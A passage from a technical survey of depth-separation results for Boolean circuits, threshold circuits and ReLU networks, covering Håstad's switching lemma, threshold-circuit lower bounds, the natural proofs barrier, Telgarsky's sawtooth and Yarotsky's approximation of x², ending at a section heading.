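Håstad solved this by treating the inputs of each bottom gate as a block. If the bottom gates are ORs, most blocks receive only 0s and 1s, with enough 1s that their OR outputs 1. In each of the other blocks, every input is either 0 or free, and a further step sets all but one of the free inputs to 0, so the OR equals the input left free. The bottom layer disappears, and what remains contains a slightly narrower Sipser function of depth d − 1.

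Håstad proved a second switching lemma for these blockwise restrictions, so a shallower circuit for the same function also loses a layer. After enough rounds, the Sipser function still has two layers of wide gates, while the other circuit has become too simple to compute it. Therefore, for every constant d, some function has a depth-d circuit of linear size but needs 2^(n^Ω(1/d)) gates at depth d − 1. Sipser had proved only a superpolynomial gap, and Yao had announced an exponential one without publishing a full proof. Klawe and colleagues had earlier proved an exponential hierarchy, but only for monotone formulas.

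Krishnan and Mossel contrast this with networks of threshold gates or ReLUs on binary inputs, where the only comparable gap for functions with a yes-or-no output is between depths 2 and 3.

### The average-case version

Håstad's theorem applies to circuits that compute a function exactly, but his functions are easy to approximate. In the example above, a random input makes nearly every bottom OR equal to 1, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is right on almost all inputs.

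Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015), in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*, adjusted the widths of the gates so that the function outputs 0 and 1 about equally often. The adjusted function still has a depth-d formula of linear size, but they proved that every circuit of depth d − 1 with at most 2^(n^(1/(6(d−1)))) gates agrees with it on at most a fraction 1/2 + n^(−Ω(1/d)) of all inputs.

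In an average-case proof, the random choices from all the rounds must together produce a uniformly random input. Håstad's blockwise restrictions don't do this, because they set the leftover free inputs of a block to a fixed value. Rossman and colleagues instead replace all the free inputs of a block with the same new variable, which they call a random projection. The block still shrinks to a single variable, and a suitable sequence of projections produces uniformly random inputs overall.

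The agreement can't be much closer to one half, because if a function has a polynomial-size circuit of depth d, one of the subcircuits feeding the output gate, which has depth at most d − 1, must agree with the function on at least 1/2 + 1/poly(n) of the inputs. The result is about growth rates, since the theorem's size limit is tiny at practical scales. For a million input bits and d = 3, it covers only circuits with at most 8 gates.

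Theorists had wanted such a theorem since the 1980s because it implies that the polynomial hierarchy never stops growing if all programs can consult the same random lookup table (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015, *The Polynomial Hierarchy, Random Oracles, and Boolean Circuits*). The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that starts with P and NP, and each class contains the ones before it.

### Why threshold gates escape

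These proofs do not extend to threshold circuits, which compute the parity of n bits at depth 2 with n + 1 gates. Furst and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that majority is hard for AND/OR circuits. Majority gates can compute parity in a few layers, so a small shallow AND/OR circuit for majority could be used to build one for parity.

The proof fails for threshold gates at its first step, because fixing most of a gate's inputs at random rarely makes it constant. Suppose we randomly fix 990,000 of the 1,000,000 inputs to a majority gate. About 495,000 of the fixed inputs are 1, give or take 500. The gate then outputs 1 when roughly half of the other 10,000 inputs are 1, so it is still close to a majority gate. Even if only 100 inputs stay free, the gate remains undetermined about 8% of the time, while an OR gate with the same inputs remains undetermined with probability 2^−999,900.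 With an 8% failure rate, the argument can't guarantee a restriction that makes all the gates constant once there are more than about a dozen of them.

Razborov and Smolensky developed another method in the 1980s, which Beame also presents. It replaces each gate with a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the gate on almost all inputs. This works for AND, OR and parity gates. No low-degree polynomial agrees with majority on almost all inputs, so constant-depth circuits built from these three types of gate need exponentially many gates to compute it. The method doesn't work for threshold gates for the same reason, since majority is a threshold gate.

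## Proofs for threshold circuits, and why they stop at small depth

Threshold circuits are the Boolean model closest to neural networks, but theorists can prove far less about them than about AND/OR circuits. Exponential lower bounds are known only up to depth 2, and only when the weights in at least one of the two layers are limited. From depth 3 on, the best known bounds for explicit functions are small powers of n.

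### Inner product at depth 2

The standard hard function is inner product, the parity of the bitwise products of two n-bit strings. A small circuit of depth 3 can compute it. For two strings of 100 bits, 100 AND gates compute the products and 101 threshold gates compute their parity, for a total of 201 gates.

Hajnal, Maass, Pudlák, Szegedy and Turán proved in *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (1993) that a depth-2 circuit needs exponentially many gates if its weights are integers bounded by a polynomial in n. The argument is easiest to follow when every weight is 1, 0 or −1.

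Suppose a depth-2 circuit with s hidden gates computes inner product, and its output gate outputs 1 when the weighted sum of the hidden gates reaches t. This sum averages at least t over the inputs where inner product is 1 and at most t − 1 over the inputs where it is 0, so the two averages differ by at least 1. Only s gates contribute to that difference, so for some hidden gate, the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1 must differ between the two groups by at least 1/s. This result is called the discriminator lemma.

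Suppose Alice holds the first string and Bob the second, and they want to evaluate one hidden gate. Alice adds up her part of the weighted sum, which has at most 101 possible values, and sends it to Bob, who can then work out the gate's output. The gate's outputs can be written in a table with a row for each of Alice's strings and a column for each of Bob's. For each value Alice might send, the 1s in the rows where she would send it form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. The gate's 1s therefore fill at most 101 rectangles, which limits how complicated the gate can be.

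Inner product has almost equally many 0s and 1s in any large rectangle. Any two rows of its table agree in exactly half the columns, so, by Lindsey's lemma, the numbers of 0s and 1s in a rectangle differ by at most 2^(3n/2). For n = 100, that is 2^−50 of the table. With 101 rectangles, a hidden gate can favour one group of inputs over the other by at most about 2 · 101 · 2^−50. This bound has to be at least 1/s, where s is the number of hidden gates, so the circuit needs at least about 5.6 trillion of them.

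The same argument has to fail for the parity of all 200 bits, because parity has a small depth-2 circuit. It does fail, since Alice can send Bob the parity of her string, and parity is therefore made of a few rectangles.

### Which weights have to be small

With larger weights, the discriminator lemma gives 1/W instead of 1/s, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the output gate's weights. The number of values Alice might send also grows. Polynomial weights weaken the bound by only a polynomial factor, so an exponential bound stays exponential. With exponential weights, both steps seem to fail, though theorists have repaired each one separately.

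Nisan repaired the step for the hidden gates in 1993, using a randomised conversation between Alice and Bob. The step can also be proved directly. If the rows of the table are sorted by Alice's part of the sum and the columns by Bob's, the gate's 1s form a staircase. Cutting a large rectangle out of the staircase leaves two smaller staircases, which can be cut in the same way. After 101 rounds nothing is left. The rectangles cut in one round share no rows or columns, so together they satisfy the same bound as a single rectangle. The estimate of 5.6 trillion gates therefore holds for arbitrary real weights in the hidden layer.

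Large weights at the output need a different argument, because 1/W may be too small to be useful. Forster, Krause and colleagues gave one in 2001 by applying Forster's theorem on the rank of matrices to threshold circuits. If n = 100 and the hidden weights are 1, 0 or −1, each hidden gate's table has at most 101 different rows, so its rank is at most 101. The output gate's weighted sum minus its threshold then has a table of rank at most 101s + 1, and the signs in that table have to match inner product. Forster proved that every table with those signs has rank at least 2^(n/2), so the circuit needs at least about 11 trillion hidden gates.

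If both layers have unrestricted weights, neither repair works. The output weights defeat the discriminator lemma, and a staircase can have full rank. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, set out the cases for polynomial-size circuits:

| Output weights | Hidden weights | Depth-2 circuits for inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Exponential size (Hajnal and colleagues) |
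| Small | Any | Exponential size (Nisan) |
| Any | Small | Exponential size (Forster) |
| Any | Any | No superpolynomial bound |

For the last row, the best general bound in *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) is linear in n, or on the order of 100 gates for two 100-bit strings. It comes from work by Roychowdhury, Orlitsky and Siu and covers threshold circuits of any depth. The 2026 paper also cites a function of Chattopadhyay and Mande that has polynomial-size depth-2 circuits with unrestricted weights but needs size 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) if the hidden weights are small. A lower bound that relies on small hidden weights can therefore be exponentially larger than the size needed without that restriction.

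Large weights reduce the depth a polynomial-size circuit needs by at most one layer, however. Muroga showed in 1971 that a threshold gate with n inputs never needs integer weights above 2^O(n log n), and Håstad later proved that some gates need weights that large. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov (1992) proved that restricting the output gate's weights can by itself exponentially increase the size needed at depth 2. But their work and that of Goldmann and Karpinski shows that any polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k has a polynomial-size equivalent of depth k + 1 with small weights. Limits on weights therefore matter when comparing depth 2 with depth 3, but they don't affect whether a problem is in TC0.

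### A hard function inside AC0

Inner product contains parity, so small AND/OR circuits of fixed depth (the class AC0) can't compute it either. Krause and Pudlák asked in 1997 whether small depth-2 majority circuits can compute every function in AC0. In *Separating AC0 from Depth-2 Majority Circuits* (2007), Sherstov proved that they can't, by giving a function in AC0 that needs depth-2 majority circuits of size 2^Ω(n^(1/5)). Allender had shown in 1989 that depth-3 majority circuits of slightly more than polynomial size can compute every function in AC0.

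Sherstov started from a function f that is hard for polynomials: no low-degree polynomial is positive exactly where f is 1. Alice receives a long string and Bob a list of positions, and the new function applies f to the bits in those positions. Sherstov proved that, under a suitable distribution of inputs, this function is nearly balanced on every large rectangle, as inner product is. The discriminator lemma then turns this into a lower bound on circuit size. The bound again describes growth rates, and for a million bits, n^(1/5) is only about 16.

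### Depth 2 with unrestricted weights

In the earlier example of a majority gate, a random restriction left the gate undetermined about 8% of the time, which is too often for the switching-lemma argument. In *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, Kane and Williams (2015) used the other 92% of cases, where the gate is determined, to prove that depth-2 threshold circuits with any weights need n^(3/2) gates and n^(5/2) wires, up to logarithmic factors, to compute Andreev's function.

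Half of the input to Andreev's function is a table of values for some function h of about log n bits. The other half consists of about log n blocks, whose parities select the table entry to output. Suppose we fix the table, and then fix the other half at random except for one bit in each block. The circuit must then compute h, possibly with some inputs negated. With k free bits, a threshold gate stays undetermined with probability at most about k/√n. Here k is about log n, so on average at most about s·log n/√n of the circuit's s gates stay undetermined.

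A counting argument completes the proof. Describing a surviving gate takes about log² n bits, and there are 2^(n/2) possible tables, so for most tables at least on the order of n/log² n gates must survive. This means s is at least on the order of n^(3/2)/log³ n. Ignoring constants, this bound exceeds n only for inputs of more than about a billion bits.

Andreev's function has depth-3 circuits with O(n) majority gates, so there is a proved polynomial gap between depths 2 and 3 with unrestricted weights. The function also has depth-2 circuits with fewer than n³ gates, so it cannot give an exponential gap.

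A different method gives larger bounds for less explicit functions. Ryan Williams showed around 2010 that slightly faster algorithms for analysing circuits can yield lower bounds. Suppose an algorithm estimates what fraction of inputs a circuit of some type accepts, and runs faster than trying all 2^n inputs by more than any polynomial factor. If every problem in some large class had small circuits of that type, a program could guess the circuits, check them with the algorithm, and solve some problems faster than the time hierarchy theorem allows. So at least one problem in the class has no small circuits of that type.

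In 2016, Tamaki and, separately, Alman, Chan and Williams used this method to prove bounds of n^(2−ε) gates at depth 2, for every ε > 0. The exponent did not improve until March 2026, when Chen and colleagues raised it to 2.5 − ε by adding random restrictions. Fixing most of the input usually leaves only about n^(2−ε/2) gates undetermined, few enough for the earlier algorithms to handle. But each of the exponentially many ways to fix the inputs leaves a different circuit. Chen and colleagues show that a list of n^(10 log n) polynomials is enough to cover them all, so the algorithm can process each polynomial once and look up the results.

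The hard function in these results is in E^NP, the class of problems that a program can solve in time 2^O(n) if it can get instant answers to NP questions. This class is much larger than P, but nobody has shown that it contains a function without polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 2. *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits* (2018) shows that such a proof would follow from slightly faster algorithms for several standard problems in computational geometry.

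No one has proved superpolynomial lower bounds even for a weaker kind of circuit, in which the output is a weighted sum of the hidden gates and must equal exactly 0 or 1. *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025) calls proving such bounds a major problem, open for decades, when each hidden gate tests whether a weighted sum equals a set value.

### Depth 3 and beyond

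The discriminator lemma can remove one majority gate from the top of a circuit. Kane and Williams used it to extend their lower bound of about n^(3/2) gates to majority votes over depth-2 threshold circuits, for a different function in P. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, this was still the best gate lower bound at depth 3 in November 2026, even for circuits whose weights are all small.

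At larger constant depths, the main results are lower bounds on the number of wires. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a depth-d threshold circuit for the parity of n bits needs at least n^(1+c·θ^(−d)) wires, where c is a positive constant and θ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The exponent approaches 1 very quickly as d grows. With c = 1 and a million input bits, the bound is 1.18 million wires at depth 5 and 1.002 million at depth 10, while a circuit needs a million wires to read every input.

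Bounds of this size are enough to prove a weak depth hierarchy. Hatami, Hoza, Tal and Tell (2023) constructed trees of AND and OR gates with depth d + 1 and O(n) wires that no threshold circuit of depth d can match with n^(1+γ) wires, where γ shrinks exponentially with d. So an extra layer provably saves wires at every fixed depth, but the proved saving is tiny.

A modest improvement to the wire bound could separate TC0 from NC1. Safran (2026) points out in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that it would be enough to prove the bound for every θ > 1, for certain problems that are among the hardest in NC1. One such problem is keeping track of five objects as they are shuffled repeatedly. If TC0 equalled NC1, threshold circuits of some fixed depth could combine m shuffles into one using at most m^k wires, for some constant k. To combine n shuffles, one could cut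 the sequence into blocks of length m, combine each block, and repeat with the results. The first round takes n·m^(k−1) wires, which is barely more than n if m is a very small power of n. Later rounds have fewer shuffles left and can use longer blocks, so the number of rounds stays small. The resulting circuits would have n^(1+c·θ^(−d)) wires for some θ above 1, so proving the bound for every θ > 1 would rule them out.

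The value of θ for parity hasn't improved in decades. Parity itself can't separate the classes, since it is in TC0.

### Smooth units

Units in neural networks usually output real numbers, which affects some of these bounds more than others. A sigmoid unit outputs a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the weighted sum of its inputs. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag showed that threshold circuits can simulate sigmoid networks at the same depth with a polynomial increase in size, if the weights are polynomially bounded and the outputs for "yes" and "no" differ by at least 1 over a polynomial. The simulation replaces each sigmoid with a staircase of threshold gates. The exponential bound for inner product at depth 2 therefore applies to these networks too.

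The wire bounds for parity do not carry over to sigmoid networks. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a depth-3 sigmoid network for parity with O(n) wires. One unit takes all n bits as input and outputs a number that encodes how many of them are 1. Each of n further units takes only that number as input and tests whether the count has reached a certain value, and the output unit combines their results. For a million bits this takes about three million wires. Threshold gates can't do the same, because a wire between them carries a single bit. A superlinear wire bound therefore has to be checked again for each type of unit, whereas an exponential bound remains exponential under any simulation that increases size at most polynomially.

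### The natural proofs barrier

In *Natural Proofs*, first presented in 1994, Razborov and Rudich gave a reason to expect lower bounds to be hard to prove at larger depths. Most lower-bound proofs apply to far more functions than their target. The proof for inner product, for example, needs only the fact that 0s and 1s nearly balance in every large rectangle of the function's table. Almost all random functions have this property, and a program can confirm it by computing a norm of the table, in time polynomial in the table's size. The proof therefore yields an efficient test that most random functions pass and that every function with a small depth-2 circuit of small weights fails.

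Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if it yields a test of this kind. A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each secret key, all of them computable by small circuits, and no efficient program can distinguish a function with a random key from a truly random function. If depth-d threshold circuits can compute such a family, a natural proof of a superpolynomial lower bound at depth d would break it, because the test would reject every function in the family and accept most random ones. The test takes time polynomial in 2^n, so the family has to withstand attacks that run that long. Keys much longer than n bits make this possible if the underlying problem is hard enough.

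Naor and Reingold constructed a candidate family from number theory. The key includes a list of n numbers, and the input bits select which ones to multiply. The function raises a fixed number to the power of their product, modulo a prime. Threshold circuits can multiply many numbers in a fixed number of layers, so the family is in TC0. Vardi and Shamir, in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, note that threshold circuits of depth 4 with polynomial weights can compute some candidate families. If one of these is secure, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more.

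The barrier limits methods of proof, so it isn't evidence that small shallow circuits exist. It also doesn't explain the lack of progress at depth 3, where nobody has found a candidate family, as Vardi and Shamir point out. A proof can avoid the barrier by using a property that few functions have or that is hard to test. Williams's method avoids it because it doesn't produce an efficient test for truth tables, but so far it has given only polynomial bounds for threshold circuits of depth 2.

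### What remains unproved

Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, lists the main open separations for threshold circuits as of August, and the November paper on sigmoid networks reports no superpolynomial bound at depth 3. Most theorists believe the following statements, but nobody has proved them:

- Some function has polynomial-size threshold circuits at depth 3 but not at depth 2, with unrestricted weights.
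- Some function has polynomial-size threshold circuits at a larger fixed depth but not at depth 3. This is open even if all weights are small.
- Some function in P is outside TC0. Nobody has proved this even for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

Theorists also haven't proved that majority, which a single threshold gate can compute, can't be computed by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and mod-6 gates. *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026) describes one approach, which so far works only for restricted polynomials.

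The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 do not change this list. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a lower bound of 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) from Anthropic's proof and 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)) from OpenAI's. OpenAI's bound for deciding whether all items in a list are different extends to majority gates, because two-input gates can count m bits with a number of gates proportional to m. But it improves on a linear bound by only a power of log n, and at any fixed depth the 1997 wire bound for parity already grows faster.

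These results make it harder to judge how long the list will last. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson admits he never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Some of the separations still missing for threshold circuits are known for ReLU networks on real inputs. But Krishnan and Mossel show that, for binary inputs and yes-or-no outputs, a strong enough separation for ReLU networks with weights of limited precision would also prove a new lower bound for threshold circuits.

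## Telgarsky's sawtooth and other gaps between shallow and very deep networks

The graph of a ReLU network with one real input consists of straight pieces. Adding units to a layer increases the number of pieces slowly, while adding a layer can double it. Matus Telgarsky used this difference to prove that shallow networks of any given depth can need exponentially many units to match much deeper ones. Nobody has proved anything comparable for threshold circuits with binary inputs.

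### Folding the interval

The building block is the tent map, T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) returns from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so t applications give a sawtooth with 2^(t−1) teeth, made of 2^t straight pieces.

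A network can compute this with two units in each of t hidden layers. Each hidden layer computes ReLU(y) and ReLU(y − 1/2), where y is the value after the previous applications, and the next layer combines them with weights 2 and −4. For t = 20, the network has 40 hidden units and the graph of its output has 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces.

In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) applied the sawtooth to a classification problem with 2^k evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The deep network labels every point correctly. Its layers all have the same weights, so a recurrent network with three units, run k times, does too. Shallow networks with too few units get at least a sixth of the points wrong. Telgarsky compares the sawtooth to parity, which also switches between 0 and 1 as often as possible.

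### Counting pieces

A network with one input and L hidden layers of m units each computes a function with at most (m + 1)^L straight pieces. A unit in the first hidden layer bends at most once, at the input where its weighted sum crosses zero. The m units therefore cut the line into at most m + 1 intervals, and on each interval every unit's output is a straight line. A weighted sum of straight lines is also a straight line, so each unit in the second layer bends at most once within each interval. The m units in that layer therefore split each interval into at most m + 1 smaller ones, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

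If the layers have different widths, the bound is the product of the numbers m + 1 for the individual layers. For a fixed total number of units, this product is largest when the layers are equally wide. The resulting minimums for the sawtooth with t = 20 are very close to what a network actually needs:

| Hidden layers | Fewest units allowed by piece counting | Units in a network that works |
|---|---|---|
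| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 2,046 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 124 | 128 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

The networks in the last column divide the 20 applications of the tent map equally among their hidden layers. With four hidden layers, for example, each layer computes five applications at once. Five applications produce a sawtooth with 32 pieces, which takes 32 ReLUs, one for the start of each piece.

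Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that, with one hidden layer, any function of one variable with p pieces needs at least p − 1 units and never more than p. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that each piece corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive units, so N hidden units can produce at most 2^N pieces at any depth. The sawtooth therefore needs at least 20 units however deep the network is.

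Adding a few hidden layers removes the need for most of the extra units. A network with one hidden layer needs about a million units, but one with four needs only 128, roughly three times as many as the 20-layer network. A network with 10 hidden layers needs no more units than one with 20.

For functions of one variable, an exponential gap is possible only if the depth of the deep network keeps growing. A network with H hidden layers has at most (m + 1)^H pieces, so a single hidden layer with that many units can replace it. For fixed H, this number is polynomial in m. Exponential gaps between two fixed depths require functions of many variables and different proofs.

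### Missing the teeth

A network with too few pieces can't compute the sawtooth exactly. Telgarsky showed that it can't approximate the sawtooth closely either, by counting how often each function crosses the value 1/2.

The sawtooth crosses 1/2 once on each of its 2^t pieces, so it alternates between below and above 1/2 over 2^t + 1 short intervals from 0 to 1. A network with P pieces crosses 1/2 at most P times, so if P is much smaller than 2^t, the network stays on one side of 1/2 for many intervals in a row. In about half of those intervals the sawtooth is on the other side, and the network differs from it by at least the sawtooth's distance from 1/2, which averages 1/4.

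Suppose P is at most a quarter of 2^t. Then the network stays on the wrong side of 1/2 throughout at least about a quarter of all the short intervals, so its average error is at least about 1/16. For comparison, a network that always outputs 1/2 has an average error of 1/4. When t = 20, a network with 262,143 units in its hidden layer still has an average error of at least about 1/16, while the deep network makes no error with 40 units.

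### The theorem and its sharper versions

Telgarsky proved the full theorem in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). For every k, there are ReLU networks with Θ(k³) layers and constant width that a network with O(k) layers can approximate only if it has Ω(2^k) units. Θ(k³) means between two constant multiples of k³. With explicit constants, the deep network has 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, and any network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average over the interval from 0 to 1. The theorem also covers inputs with any number of variables, because the deep network can ignore all but one of them.

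The theorem is weak for small k. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, but the theorem only excludes shallow networks with up to 1,024. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network of 20 layers needs more than a million to match it.

The deep network in the theorem has k³ layers because the shallow network may use many types of unit, including ReLUs, threshold gates, units that output the largest of their inputs, and units that compute polynomials. Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, so k layers of polynomial units can oscillate more often than k layers of ReLUs. The proof has to allow for the fastest oscillation any of these types can produce. The theorem also covers weighted sums of decision trees, a common alternative to neural networks, which need about 2^(k³) nodes in total to approximate the same function.

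If every unit in the shallow network is a ReLU, the deep network needs only about k² layers. A ReLU network with k hidden layers and 2^k units has at most 2^(k²) pieces for k ≥ 2, and k² + 2 applications of the tent map give four times as many. NYU Tandon's *The role of depth* (2022) gives a similar proof, and a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington states the result with an average error of at least 1/32. For k = 20, the deep network has 402 hidden layers and 804 hidden units, and the shallow one still needs more than a million units.

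Arora and colleagues also improved the theorem. They first noted that for Telgarsky's pair of depths, k³ and k, piece counting gives a bound of order 2^(k²) for ReLU networks rather than 2^k. They then let each layer of the deep network produce k pieces instead of 2. Their hard functions can be computed with k² hidden layers and k³ units in total, but a network with k hidden layers needs at least k^(k+1)/2 − 1 units to compute them. For k = 10, the deep network has 1,000 units and the shallow one needs at least about 50 billion. They also proved a similar bound for approximation.

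The teeth in Arora and colleagues' construction can have different widths, which can vary continuously, so their functions form a continuous family, though still a very special one. The 2015 result and Håstad's result for parity each cover only a countable list of functions, which Telgarsky had named as a weakness.

### How steep the sawtooth is

The usual objection to the sawtooth is that its Lipschitz constant is 2^t. For t = 20, changing the input by less than one millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. Few quantities people want a network to predict change this sharply. Telgarsky mentioned the problem in 2015, warning that a statistical analysis based on Lipschitz constants could "inadvertently erase the benefits of depth".

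NYU Tandon adds that the sawtooth is fragile, because even a little noise in the weights greatly reduces the number of pieces. The size of the reduction depends on the noise. If every tent reaches 0.9 instead of 1, then after 20 applications the graph rises or falls with a slope of 1.8^20, or about 127,000, everywhere on the interval. Since the output stays between 0 and 0.9, the graph must still have more than 140,000 pieces, and a single hidden layer still needs at least that many units. Errors that differ from layer to layer could reduce the number of pieces further. This calculation doesn't show whether training would ever find such weights.

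A more important limitation is the form of the input. The same lecture notes describe the sawtooth as a "bit-extractor". If x is written in binary, applying the tent map 20 times discards the first 19 digits after the point. The output is the number formed by the digits after the 20th if the 20th digit is 0, and 1 minus that number if it is 1.

So the function is very easy to compute if each digit of x is a separate input. Let b be the 20th digit and z the number formed by the later digits, which is a weighted sum of them. The output is then ReLU(z − b) + ReLU(b − z), which takes two units in one hidden layer. The shallow network needs its million units to extract the 20th digit from a single real number. The sawtooth therefore doesn't help prove lower bounds for threshold circuits, whose inputs are bits.

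### Approximating x²

Functions that are not steep can also show a gap between deep and shallow networks. The simplest example is x² between 0 and 1, where its slope never exceeds 2. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) showed that a deep network can approximate x² to within ε with a number of units proportional to log(1/ε). Liang and Srikant showed this independently.

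Yarotsky's construction uses the sawtooth again. It starts with the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which equals x² at both ends and is too high in between. Subtracting T(x)/4 corrects the value at 1/2. Subtracting T(T(x))/16 corrects the values at 1/4 and 3/4 without affecting the earlier points, since T(T(x)) is 0 there. After s corrections, the result equals x² at 2^s + 1 evenly spaced points and is a straight line between neighbouring points. Its largest error is 1/4^(s+1).

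Each correction takes one hidden layer. Two units compute the next sawtooth, and a third carries the running total, which is never negative, so a ReLU passes it on unchanged. The sawtooth in correction s has slope 2^s, but the network divides it by 4^s, so each correction is flatter than the last. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar network with width at most 5 and depth at most ⌈log₂(1/ε)/2⌉ + 1.

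The lower bound for shallow networks comes from counting pieces. A straight line can stay within ε of x² only over an interval of length at most √(8ε). Any approximation therefore needs at least 1/√(8ε) pieces, and (m + 1)^L limits how many a network can have. This gives the following numbers:

| Largest error | Deep network | Minimum with one hidden layer | Minimum with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
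| 10^−3 | 11 units in 4 hidden layers | 11 units | 5 units |
| 10^−6 | 26 units in 9 hidden layers | 353 units | 36 units |
| 10^−12 | 56 units in 19 hidden layers | 353,553 units | 1,188 units |

At an error of one in a thousand, a single hidden layer of 12 units is enough, so a deep network has no useful advantage in size. The gap becomes large only at high accuracy. It is exponential in the number of correct digits, but in terms of 1/ε, the deep network grows as a logarithm and the shallow one as a power.

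Yarotsky proved the same kind of lower bound for every nonlinear function with continuous second derivatives. A network with H hidden layers needs at least a constant times ε^(−1/(2H)) units, with the constant depending on the function and on H. For a function of several variables, Yarotsky picks a short line segment along which the function curves and counts the pieces there. Liang and Srikant proved a similar bound for convex functions, and their deep networks used both ReLUs and threshold gates.

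These bounds concern the largest error anywhere, but a shallow network can't do much better on x² when the error is averaged instead. The best straight line over an interval of length h contributes h^5/180 to the average squared error, and adding this up over P pieces gives at least 1/(180·P⁴). At any fixed depth, the number of units therefore still has to grow like a power of 1/ε. Safran and Shamir proved lower bounds for average squared error in 2017 that cover smooth nonlinear functions in general.

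A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. It can therefore approximate any fixed polynomial to within an error ε using a number of units proportional to log(1/ε). Depth exponentially reduces the number of units needed for some smooth functions, but not for smooth functions in general, most of which are harder to approximate. For functions of d variables with n bounded derivatives, Yarotsky's deep networks have about ε^(−d/n)·log(1/ε) units. If the same arrangement of units has to work for every such function, with only the weights changing, no network of logarithmic depth can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With ten variables, two derivatives and an error of 0.01, ε^(−d/n) is 10^10.

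The objection about steepness does not apply to the x² example, but the example still depends on the network receiving x as a single real number. If N binary digits of x arrive on separate wires, squaring is ordinary multiplication, which is in TC0.

### An exact product of binary choices

Krishnan and Mossel study a product of square roots of primes. It gives a gap for binary inputs, but only because the output has to be an exact real number. With three bits and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30.

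The deep network goes through the bits one at a time and keeps a running product a. For a bit x with prime p, it computes

ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(a√p − M(1 − x)),

where M is a constant larger than any product that can occur. If x = 0, the second term is 0 and the result is a. If x = 1, the first term is 0 and the result is a√p. The output unit adds the last pair of terms, which is why the depth is n + 1 rather than n.

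Counting pieces can't prove that shallow networks need to be wide, because only the values at the 2^n binary inputs matter and a shallow network can behave arbitrarily between them. Krishnan and Mossel therefore count paths. When all the units on a path are active, the path contributes the product of its weights to the output. The input determines which paths contribute but doesn't change their products, so every output is a sum of numbers from one fixed list. If every layer receives the inputs, the list has at most (n + 1)(w + w² + … + w^(d−1)) numbers, which is of order w^d when w is at least n. By a theorem Besicovitch proved in 1940, the 2^n square roots are linearly independent over the rationals. A list whose sums include them all must have at least 2^n numbers, so w^d = Ω(2^n).

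As with the sawtooth, the required width falls quickly as depth increases. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, it drops from about a million at depth 5 to about 550 at depth 11. For n bits, a network whose width is polynomial in n needs a depth of at least order n/log n.

The proof needs infinite precision, and the numbers in the deep network get very large. The 100th prime is 541, so Krishnan and Mossel's constant M for 100 bits is (√541)^100, or about 10^137. More seriously, the argument fails once the outputs are rounded. Rounded outputs are rational, and every rational number is a rational multiple of 1, so the path-counting argument then shows only that the list needs at least one number.

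The rounded product is in TC0, so this is not just a weakness of the proof. To compute N bits of the answer, the circuit that adds logarithms and exponentiates the sum needs each logarithm to only about N + O(log n) bits, and it can exponentiate using the first terms of a power series. So polynomially many gates and a fixed depth are enough even if the answer must be correct to n^10 bits.

To get a gap that survives rounding, Krishnan and Mossel suggest looking for functions whose outputs stay a measurable distance from satisfying the exact relations. The distance could be as small as 2^(−poly(n)), but it must remain after rounding to polynomially many bits. Number theorists have tools for proving bounds of this type. The square roots of primes won't work, and the paper leaves finding a suitable function as an open problem.

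## Proofs that one extra layer saves exponential width

For some functions of d real inputs, a single extra layer reduces the width a network needs from exponential in d to polynomial. The first proof, from 2015, compares depths 2 and 3. The first proof for every pair of consecutive depths is from August 2026. How relevant these theorems are to ordinary networks depends on the inputs, weights and accuracy they assume.

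### Functions that vary in every direction

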